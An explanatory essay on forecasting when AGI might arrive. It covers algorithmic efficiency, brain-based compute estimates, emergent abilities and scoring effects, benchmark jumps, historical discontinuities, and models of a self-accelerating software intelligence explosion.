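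This link to compute makes the discovery of a particular method easier to predict, but not the size of the gain. Forethought points out that larger training runs may make possible methods with no precedent in smaller ones, so past gains may be a poor guide to future ones. Even the gains from known methods are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a "mixture of experts" design doubles efficiency at any scale. Two other studies that Forethought cites found that the design's advantage grows with compute, but one estimated it as 7-fold at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other as 20-fold at only $10^{20}$ FLOP.

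Slower compute growth would also slow the gains from algorithms like the Transformer. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 1.5-fold a year, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow about 1.2-fold a year instead of 1.9-fold. New ideas could still make up the difference, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that algorithms will keep improving threefold a year whatever happens to compute.

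### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 shows how much a better method can lower the compute needed. If it had followed the trend of earlier models, its first stage of training would have taken about $10^{27}$ FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, and still did better on many useful tasks.

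Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to reinforcement learning. Most language models had used about 100 times more compute in the first stage of training than in later stages. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make the later stages much more useful by training models to reason before answering. As a rough illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million in the first stage and $2 million afterwards could now reach the same performance with $20 million in the first stage and the same $2 million afterwards. The new method was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in first-stage compute, which takes about 17 months if compute grows fivefold a year.

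Making models larger still improved them. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* uses eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate how much ten times the first-stage compute should have improved GPT-4.5 over GPT-4. GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as this trend predicted, but OpenAI had found a cheaper way to make progress. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used a smaller model for GPT-5 because applying the new method to a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time, data and compute for experiments.

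The compute trend didn't show when this change would come, but the method probably couldn't have worked much earlier. A model that almost never finds the correct answer has very little to learn from. Ho thinks reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. In this case, compute may have set the earliest useful date, and researchers then had to find out how to use that compute.

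Although GPT-5's final training run saved compute, developing the model probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A new method can therefore lower the threshold for training AGI while the compute needed to develop it keeps rising.

### The case for AGI on very little hardware

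Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to prepare for AI that works like one, thinks a much bigger drop in the compute needed for AGI is possible. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become AGI and that the right learning method could run on roughly one consumer gaming chip. By AGI he means systems that can, for example, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

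His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which has about 100 million similar units. He sees it as a nearly uniform learning system that starts out knowing very little. The genome that describes the whole brain is fairly small, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet the same brain design learned to farm, do science and build rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found, and that today's companies are using enormous amounts of compute to make up for not having it.

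Byrnes estimates that the right method would need one-thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. With GPT-4 as the baseline, that is about $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP, which 100 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed could perform in about six days. Today's largest training run uses about 150,000 times as much. On this view, the compute available is already far above the threshold for AGI, a situation called a hardware overhang.

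The date would then depend almost entirely on when somebody has the insight. Byrnes guesses 5 to 25 years, without much confidence. He expects the arrival to be sudden, because turning an unimpressive version of the method into superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research and two years of calendar time. That step might even happen within a single training run. He also expects there to be enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies, so running it at scale wouldn't cause a long delay.

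Byrnes attributes the power of language models mostly to imitating human text, which makes them useful early but leaves them nothing to imitate beyond human knowledge. A brain-like system would instead have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did with chess. The hard part would be getting it to understand language and do useful work. After that, he thinks, it could pass human level with little more effort.

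### How much compute would the search take?

Finding the method could take far more compute than the final training run. Suppose researchers needed 10,000 failed runs of $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP before one succeeded. The search would take $2\times10^{26}$ FLOP, or about 19 months on 10,000 H100s. A small group couldn't afford this, but it is only about a fifteenth of the compute in today's largest training run. So if Byrnes is right about the requirement, a lack of compute is unlikely to delay a large company.

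It also means that many people could already have found the method. GPT-3 took about $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020, so laboratories have been able to afford runs of the necessary size for at least six years. Byrnes admits that the breakthroughs behind valuable technologies rarely come much later than they could have, but he gives wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction as exceptions. Few laboratories are looking for brain-like methods, so the failure to find one is weaker evidence than the huge spending on AI suggests. But neuroscientists have studied the cortex for decades without agreeing on how it works, and we can't predict from the compute trend when they will.

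The gain Byrnes predicts would also be far larger than any recorded so far. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 77-fold with the compute available in 2017, which is less than two orders of magnitude. A method that achieved AGI with a 150,000th of the compute in today's largest run would save more than five. Byrnes expects such a large gain because he thinks language models are the wrong kind of system, so this comparison counts against his prediction only to the extent that new methods tend to resemble old ones.

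First versions of a method also tend to be inefficient. Researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and the early advice about dividing compute between parameters and data was wrong. Settings that suited older networks can harm new ones, and researchers can only discover this by trying. A brain-like method would probably need much more compute at first than it eventually required.

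This could make the arrival less sudden. Rough versions might first produce useful systems that were clearly below human level, and companies would notice and invest. However, the overhang could make up for a lot of inefficiency. Even if the first version wasted 99.9 percent of its compute, it would need only $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, as much as GPT-4. Byrnes expects researchers to make the easy efficiency gains while the method still looks irrelevant, and thinks the large literature on the brain would help them solve the remaining problems quickly.

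That last claim is harder to accept. Even with many papers about the brain's details, an engineer may not know which details matter, especially if scientists have misunderstood the brain's basic method. Byrnes replies that something would have to hold back progress after the method had started to work, and he can't see what that would be. But the difficulties with large networks weren't obvious before people built them, and a new method could also have difficulties that aren't obvious yet.

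### What the brain shows about the minimum

The brain is good evidence that AGI doesn't need as much compute as today's largest training runs. Carlsmith's range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP a second, over a billion seconds of life, gives $10^{22}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* puts the computation in 30 years of human learning at $10^{23}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP. Byrnes's estimate is therefore near the bottom of the plausible range, but even the top of that range, $10^{26}$ FLOP, is well below the $3\times10^{27}$ FLOP of today's largest run.

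The largest data centres have a smaller advantage over the brain once memory traffic is counted, but they still have one. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* points out that a brain moves about one byte of memory for each FLOP, while AI chips move hundreds of times fewer bytes per FLOP. If a lifetime of learning means moving $10^{24}$ bytes, a million H100s would need about three and a half days to do it. So the largest data centres could probably repeat a human lifetime of learning, if anyone knew the method and it ran efficiently on their chips.

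A better method might need less computation than the brain, since evolution had to work with cells and a limited energy supply. However, a lifetime's computation leaves out what evolution built into the brain before birth. The small genome limits how complicated this starting design can be, but only loosely. Its 750 million bytes could hold about 140 million words of English text, which is enough for a complex design.

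The brain therefore makes a hardware overhang plausible, but it is very weak evidence about how soon anyone will find a way to use it. Progress in language models won't settle that either. If they learn to found and run companies on their own, Byrnes will have been wrong about their limits, but a method that needs much less compute could still exist. Discovering it would then sharply reduce the compute needed for AGI, but wouldn't determine when AGI arrives.

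## Whether abilities jump when a threshold is crossed

People who expect AGI to arrive suddenly usually assume that a model can stay well short of human ability until it has enough compute, memory and data, and then gain the missing abilities almost at once. Researchers have measured how particular abilities develop as models grow, and some seem to appear suddenly.

### Abilities that only larger models have

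*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Performance stays close to random guessing over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rises well above that level. GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers until training compute reached about $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models needed $10^{23}$. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

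The Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, bears on the dispute over whether AGI needs a new idea. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training task was to blame, and suggested trying a different kind of network. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same basic design and about eight times as much compute, and it did better than chance. So failure at one scale is weak evidence that a method can never work, though this example doesn't show that every other missing ability will appear with scale.

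Wei and colleagues warn that these thresholds aren't fixed, because better training data can lower them.

### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that most of these jumps come from how tasks are scored. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and a model gets credit only if every step is right. A modest improvement in each step can then raise its score sharply. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task about 35 percent of the time ($0.9^{10}\approx0.35$), while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes it about 90 percent of the time.

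A scaling law shows how this looks as models grow. If $\ell$ is the prediction error per step, the model gets a step right with probability $e^{-\ell}$, and gets all $n$ steps right with probability

$$e^{-n\ell},$$

assuming that mistakes are independent. Suppose the error halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute, relative to the smallest model | Success on one step | Success on all ten steps |
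|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 67% | 2% |
| 100 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 97.5% | 78% |

The smallest model solves about one problem in 3,000, so it would probably score zero on a test with a few hundred questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Improvement looked sudden when they required a perfect answer, but gradual when they counted how many digits were wrong. Using many more questions showed that even the smallest models did slightly better than chance. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving full credit or none on multiple-choice questions.

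This makes the jumps easier to predict, but they still matter because many real jobs are all-or-nothing. For example, a program with one wrong line may not run at all. An employer who tried the first two models in the table would find them useless, though someone measuring how well they did single steps could see that a useful model was coming.

The jump also takes longer than it appears to on a graph. Going from 2 to 61 percent takes a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or about two and a half years if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. The jump can look instantaneous when there are few models to compare. The GPT-3 family that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had only four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

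The same arithmetic applies to time horizons. If a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate per hour of work, halving that rate doubles the length of task it can complete half the time. Under the same assumption, the length it can complete 80 percent of the time is about a third of its 50 percent horizon, or roughly five hours for a model with a 16-hour horizon. The measured figure is only two or three hours. Models therefore seem to fail some tasks for reasons other than length, and a steady fall in the error rate may not fix those failures.

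### Thresholds that remain with better scoring

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and thought it incomplete, because some jumps occur on tests where the model only has to choose a category. To examine this more closely, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared their test scores with their prediction error (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*).

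On eight of the twelve tests, scores rose steadily as the error fell. On the other four, exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, models of every size did no better than guessing until their error fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions by the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and scores still stayed flat until that threshold. A second continuous measure did improve before the threshold, but they doubt that this reflects any skill at the task.

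Scoring alone doesn't easily explain these results. But scores rose gradually after the threshold, so the ability only began to improve there and was not yet complete. The 2.2 threshold depends on the training text and how engineers split it into tokens, so it can't be applied to other models.

Some small networks have thresholds that don't depend on how their answers are scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a Transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. It is not known whether any ability that today's much larger models lack has a similar minimum.

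Forecasters can't use this method to predict when AGI will arrive, though. Du and colleagues found their threshold by looking at models on both sides of it, and no model has reached AGI.

### Finding a threshold in advance

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to locate some thresholds from below. Finetuning means training an existing model a little further on examples of one task. This makes the ability appear in weaker models, and the more examples the researchers use, the weaker the model can be. Snell and colleagues fitted a curve to this shift,

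$$E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C,$$

where $D$ is the number of examples, $E$ is the prediction error at which the ability first appears, and the other letters come from the fit. They then extended the curve down to the few examples that an ordinary prompt contains, which gives the threshold for a model without finetuning.

They fitted the curve to versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The curve predicted the threshold closely on all four tests. They then repeated the exercise with weaker and weaker models to see how early they could still predict the threshold.

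| Test | How much less compute the predicting model used than the first capable one |
|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 4.3× |
| Mathematical word problems | 3.9× |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3× |
| Common-sense questions | 1.9× |

If compute grows fourfold a year, this gives about six months to a year of warning. OpenAI has predicted performance much further ahead, across a thousandfold increase in compute, but for tasks on which models already do better than chance.

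The method also needs a test and training examples for the ability being predicted. These are easy to get for exam questions, but they don't exist for most of the work that AGI would have to do. Snell and colleagues add that finetuning on one task may help less when a model has to combine many skills. A forecaster might therefore be able to predict a new exam result a year ahead without getting similar warning of AGI.

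### When identical training runs turn out differently

Graphs of emergent abilities usually show one training run for each model size. A number called the seed determines the random values each run starts from and the random order of its training examples. If a different seed can change the result, a jump between two models may partly be luck.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested this by training 200 small Transformers at each model size, identical except for the random seed. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers to see whether they had learned a general method. At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed, with few in between.

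As the networks got larger, the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. But the share of networks that got more than 20 percent of the answers right rose gradually, and so did the average score. A larger network was more likely to learn the method, but a single run showed only whether that network happened to learn it. In a similar experiment with counting, Zhao and colleagues could produce either a sudden jump or an almost straight line from the same data and settings by choosing different random seeds.

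Right-or-wrong scoring doesn't explain the split. The two groups still appeared when answers were scored by the prediction error on their worst digit, a measure that changes continuously.

The addition task also had a real minimum network size. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, but most runs still failed until the networks were considerably larger. Someone who trained only one network per size would probably have overestimated the minimum. In the counting experiment, widening the networks lowered the odds of success over part of the range before raising them, though the successful networks kept improving.

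To test larger models without training each from scratch, Zhao and colleagues took the language model Qwen2.5 and replaced its final layers with random numbers. They then continued training the half-billion-parameter version on news articles mixed with exam questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5 percent exam questions, almost every run failed even to give answers in the required format. With 10 percent, the runs split into successes and failures. Above 20 percent, all 80 runs did about as well as guessing or better. A model three times larger succeeded consistently with 10 percent.

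### How much luck this adds to the date

If AGI behaves like 40-digit addition, the same resources could produce it in one laboratory and not in another. Suppose a laboratory trains one new model a year, and the chance of success rises from 10 percent in the first year to 30, 60 and then 90 percent. The chance that the laboratory has AGI is 37 percent after two years and over 97 percent after four. The date could therefore vary by several years through luck, even though the odds rise on a fixed schedule.

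If five independent laboratories work on the same schedule, the chance that at least one succeeds within two years is 90 percent. Competition makes the timing depend much less on luck, as it does for discoveries, unless the laboratories all make the same mistake.

A failed run would also be weaker evidence about the compute requirement than it seems. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain amount of compute is enough for AGI. If enough compute guaranteed success, one failure would lower that estimate to zero. If enough compute gives only a 30 percent chance of success, one failure lowers the estimate to 41 percent. Even then, seven years without AGI would almost refute the idea that compute is enough, as in the test described earlier, because a laboratory would have many attempts and the chance of success would keep rising.

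Luck probably matters less in the largest runs. The split in the Qwen experiment mostly concerned whether the model answered in the right format, which is a far simpler ability than running a company. The overall prediction error barely varied between seeds. If one ability fails to develop, a laboratory can also add training data for it instead of repeating the entire run. In the Qwen experiment, doubling the share of exam questions was enough to fix the failed runs. But nobody has trained a leading model a hundred times to measure how much its abilities vary, and the cost makes it unlikely that anyone will.

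### A test that jumps while the average climbs

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out by experimenting. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September, using the foundation's standard software. The leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, rose only slightly faster than usual. According to Epoch AI, it went from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 to 15.

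Both can be true because a single test responds to only a narrow range of ability. Analysts often model the chance that a system passes a test as

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the system's general ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the test, and $a$ is how sharply the test separates weaker systems from stronger ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this formula to combine mathematics tests into one scale. Far below $b$, a large gain in ability hardly changes the score, while near $b$ a small gain changes it a lot.

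If we treat the ARC-AGI-3 score as a pass rate, the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent increases $a(\theta-b)$ by about 5.8. The index would normally gain around 7 points in that time, so $a$ must be about 0.8 per point. At that value, a score would rise from 10 to 90 percent in about four months of ordinary progress. Perhaps the puzzles are similar enough in difficulty to produce such a steep rise. Or models may have improved much faster at this kind of puzzle than at other things, which would barely raise an index of many tests.

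The foundation also looks for puzzles that people find easy and current models fail, so scores on its test start near zero and have plenty of room to jump. A score can depend partly on the software around the model. With features that OpenAI had designed for managing a long context, Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day, a gain of 37 points without any more training.

On a broad measure, nothing close to a historical discontinuity has happened. The leading index score was 161 in the middle of 2026, so even if Astra had gained the next six points in one step, the jump would have equalled about five months of progress. The clearest break in recent years came with reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined, and that a single jump followed by growth two to three times as fast as before fit the data best. Those three measures focus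 on programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

That break came from a new method. Larger training runs alone have produced less dramatic gains. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps. GPT-5 probably used only two or three times GPT-4's compute, so Grok 4, which used about 25 times as much as GPT-4, is a better example. Greenblatt had thought that time horizons might reach eight hours by then, but they hadn't. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 to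 15 percent.

He also expected horizons to double roughly every 170 days over the following two years. They have since doubled faster, about every four months, which is evidence of a steeper trend. A steep trend can bring AGI soon without any single jump in ability.

AGI could arrive abruptly even if the index rises smoothly, because the index averages over abilities, while AGI has to be good at virtually all of them. If models were already excellent at almost everything and lacked only the ability to learn from months of experience, a method that supplied it might complete AGI while adding only a few points to the index.

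### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for abrupt progress in other technologies. In an update, *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reported results for 37 trends. Ten events clearly advanced some measure by more than 100 years' worth of progress at once, which AI Impacts calls a large discontinuity. Five more advanced a measure by 10 to 100 years' worth, which it calls moderate.

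Nuclear weapons are the obvious example of a jump in ability, because they multiplied the explosive power of a given weight of material. High-temperature superconductors also produced a jump, equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

The counts are larger if they include less certain cases. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* lists 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, across 38 trends. Of those jumps, 39 were equal to a century or more. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more.

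These results give at most a loose upper limit on how common jumps are, because the researchers deliberately looked for cases that seemed discontinuous. AI Impacts (2019) warns that this heavily skews the sample. As a rough illustration, if each of the 37 trends covered a century, fifteen clear jumps would mean about a 4 percent chance per decade that a given trend had one, even in a sample chosen to contain them.

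This is fairly good evidence against expecting a jump just because AGI is an important technology. It is weaker evidence that the arrival would feel gradual, because AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. Effective compute in AI grows more than tenfold a year, so even one year of progress is enormous. AI could go from helping with most office work to doing nearly all of it in two years without AI Impacts recording a discontinuity.

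### From chimpanzees to people

The best-known argument that intelligence can jump at a threshold comes from human evolution. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, makes this argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on its website If Anyone Builds It. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and people have no special module for engineering. The biggest visible difference is that human brains are three to four times larger. Brains grew gradually as humans evolved, yet only people have gone to the moon. A modest increase in the same material therefore seems to have produced a huge difference in ability.

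MIRI compares a jump in AI abilities to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads on average to 0.99 new ones, the number of neutrons falls to about a 23,000th of its starting value after 1,000 generations. If each leads to 1.01, the number grows about 21,000-fold. The physics of each collision is the same in both cases, and a small change in the amount of uranium determines which one occurs. MIRI thinks AI will probably cross thresholds like this, but says that nobody knows where they are. A model three or four times larger might be enough to cross one, or AI might need a new design and a decade of research. MIRI's argument that superintelligent AI would be fatal doesn't depend on a jump.

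In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts rejects the inference. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and it isn't clear that early humans were dramatically better at those than their relatives were. Skill at science and engineering was a side effect. If evolution had selected for that skill all along, there might have been animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were recognisably humanlike but somewhat worse at everything.

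Paul Christiano gave a similar answer in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. AI companies, unlike evolution, try to make every new system more useful, so he expects that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that has already had large effects.

This reply is convincing for abilities that companies can measure and know how to improve, but weaker for an ability they want and don't know how to produce. Researchers have tried for years to build models that keep learning from experience, but they haven't produced a series of gradually improving versions. MIRI mentions long-term memory as one possible missing piece.

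AI Impacts also doubts that the difference lies in individual brains. People may have succeeded mainly because language lets them share discoveries, so each generation starts with what earlier ones learned. This process could have a threshold, like a chain reaction, with knowledge accumulating only if people pass on more than they forget. But language models already learn from centuries of human writing, so they may never face that threshold. The closest equivalent for AI would be a software feedback loop.

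Brain size alone is a poor guide. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and MIRI cites an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. That 1,200-fold increase in four years is equivalent to repeating the fourfold growth from chimpanzee to human brains more than five times. The models improved greatly, but none of those fourfold increases produced AGI. A threshold may still lie further on, but the comparison with chimpanzees gives no reason to expect it at the next fourfold increase.

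### Would the value of AI jump?

The value of AI's abilities might jump even if the abilities themselves improve gradually. A small improvement to a boat adds little value unless it lets the boat reach another island. Similarly, AI could become far more valuable once it is just good enough to replace people.

AI Impacts replies that investors would smooth out such a jump. Suppose a gun that fires bullets at 500 metres a second is worth a hundred times as much as a slightly slower one. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make it, so the first ones would be very expensive and buyers would gain little. Similarly, nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram, but not obviously in explosive power per dollar. If AGI follows the same pattern, the first system might be too expensive for most uses, and its economic effects would grow as the price fell.

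But this only works if developers know where the threshold is and can reach it by spending more. People know the value of a 500-metre-a-second gun before anyone makes one. If nobody knows how much compute AGI needs, or if it depends on a new idea, extra money may not bring it forward, and the first version could be cheap. A hardware overhang would make a cheap first version more likely.

Value could also jump when an AI gains the last ability a job requires. Suppose a job requires ten abilities, and an AI is 99 percent reliable at nine of them and 10 percent reliable at the tenth. It would complete the whole job about 9 percent of the time. Improving only the tenth ability to 99 percent would raise this to 90 percent. The first AI able to do the entire job would probably also be much faster than a person and better at several parts of it.

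AI Impacts points out that people can often supply the abilities that AI still lacks. For years, people have driven while computers navigated, so self-driving cars don't bring a sudden improvement in navigation. Where people and AI can divide the work, they can get much of the value before AGI arrives. This works less well when speed matters. If an AI finishes nine parts of a job in a minute and a person needs an hour for the tenth, the job still takes about an hour. Soon after the AI can do the tenth part too, the job becomes about 60 times faster.

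## How AI that speeds up AI research changes the timing

When people and AI share the work, the parts that people still do limit the speed of AI research. If AI did all the work, that limit would disappear, and every improvement in AI would also improve the systems working on the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion".

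AI could speed up chip design too, but new factories take years to build, while better software works immediately on chips a laboratory already has. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) therefore examines how far the software feedback loop could go on a fixed stock of chips. It considers what would happen once AI could replace anyone who does AI research remotely. Such AI would be narrower than AGI, so it could come first. The threshold here is the point at which AI contributes enough to research for progress to become self-sustaining.

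### When progress feeds itself

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which speeds up research. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Which effect is stronger depends on $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

If $r$ stays constant, doubling efficiency requires $2^{1/r}$ times as much cumulative effort. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the one before. Once AI does all the research, it also has twice as many researchers for each successive doubling, so the time each one takes changes by a factor of

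$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{1/r-1}.$$

If $r$ is above 1, this factor is less than one and progress accelerates. If $r$ is below 1, progress fades.

| $r$ | First doubling | Second | Third | Efficiency gain in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 days | 120 days | 240 days | 7× |
| 0.8 | 60 days | 71 days | 85 days | 21× |
| 1 | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days | 68× |
| 1.2 | 60 days | 53 days | 48 days | 690× |
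| 2 | 60 days | 42 days | 30 days | Unlimited after 205 days |

*An illustration that assumes a first doubling of 60 days.*

The last row of the table is impossible, since no program can be infinitely efficient. As software approached the best that the chips allow, $r$ would have to fall. But even a fading loop can produce a lot of progress. With $r$ at 0.8, the first year would bring nearly three years' worth of gains at the past rate of algorithmic improvement, which is about threefold a year. An observer would need several months to tell this case from the one with $r$ at 1.2, because their second doublings differ by only 18 days.

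Progress would start fast because a laboratory could run so many researchers. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, compared with six for training. If a laboratory trained a model on $D$ tokens in $T$ seconds, and each copy produces 13 tokens (about ten words) a second, the same chips could run

$$\frac{6ND/T}{2N\times13}=\frac{3D}{13\,T}$$

copies. For a 100-day run, that is about 210,000 copies with 8 trillion tokens and 2.7 million with 100 trillion. Eth and Davidson similarly put the number at hundreds of thousands in 2025 and expected many millions within a few years. Limited memory would reduce these numbers on long tasks. The first AI researchers might also need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect that cost to fall quickly. As a rough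 guess, they think full automation could shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from six months to one or two.

### Is r above 1?

A forecaster can estimate $r$ by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson base their six-month doubling time for efficiency on two trends. Ho and colleagues found that the training compute needed halved every eight months, and the price of running a language model has halved about every four months. The price trend also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so Eth and Davidson chose a figure between the two. $r$ is then above 1 if cumulative research effort takes longer than six months to double. Using the number of human researchers as their measure of effort, they conclude that it probably does, and that the loop could therefore overcome diminishing returns.

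This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If research effort doubles every nine months and efficiency doubles every six, $r$ is 1.5. But Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months for efficiency to double, which puts $r$ anywhere from 1.8 down to 0.64. Patel and Han measured a slower rate of 1.57-fold a year, which gives about 0.5. Other fields don't narrow the range much. The compute needed to train a program for the game Dota halved every 25 days, while nearly half of the algorithm families in a broader survey hardly improved over several decades.

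The estimate also gives researchers credit for progress that may have come from their chips. Laboratories have hired more people, but they have also bought far more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

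Suppose efficiency doubles 1.5 times each time cumulative research, measured by this combined input, doubles. With a fixed stock of chips, only labour grows, so the effective value of $r$ falls to $0.55\times1.5\approx0.83$. Counting compute as a research input can therefore mean that the feedback loop fades instead of accelerating.

### Experiments need chips

In Greenblatt's formula, unlimited labour can still produce unlimited speed. Some critics think even that is too optimistic, because AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, and beyond some point extra researchers would be left waiting for chips.

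Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson wrote, puts this objection in terms of a standard economic formula:

$$Y=\left[\tfrac12K^{\rho}+\tfrac12L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is compute and $L$ is research labour, all relative to today, and $\rho$ measures how well labour and compute can replace each other. If $\rho$ is negative and compute stays fixed, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the pace approaches a ceiling of $2^{-1/\rho}$. With $\rho=-0.2$, the ceiling is $2^5=32$ times today's pace.

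| Research labour, relative to today | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=-0.2$ | $\rho=-0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3.2× | 2.8× | 2.4× |
| 100× | 10× | 6× | 3.9× |
| 1,000× | 32× | 10× | 4.9× |
| 1,000,000× | 1,000× | 24× | 5.6× |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32× | 5.7× |

*Pace of software progress on a fixed stock of chips, calculated from the formula.*

Epoch AI suggested −0.4, based on a study of American manufacturing. Estimates for the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which put the ceiling at about 2 to 100 times today's pace. Because ideas also get harder to find, progress near a ceiling would eventually slow.

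Davidson thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. The economic studies typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, so nobody has tested the formula on a thousandfold change. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. When eight AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee, their median guess was six times. Labour and capital also seem to replace each other more easily over long periods, perhaps because companies reorganise their work, which fast AI researchers might be able to do in weeks.

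His best reply is that laboratories need experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, with models of the same ability. A critic could answer that only experiments nearly as large as the leading models matter, and that their number is fixed. That number has actually fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence that a shortage of large experiments doesn't stop progress. It doesn't show that small experiments are nearly as useful, and many ideas that work at small scale fail in larger models.

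Davidson also thinks a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible. He argues that an unlimited supply of excellent researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every other part of the process. They could also work on improvements that need few experiments, such as better tools around a finished model. These suggestions are reasonable, but the numbers are his own judgment after talking with AI researchers.

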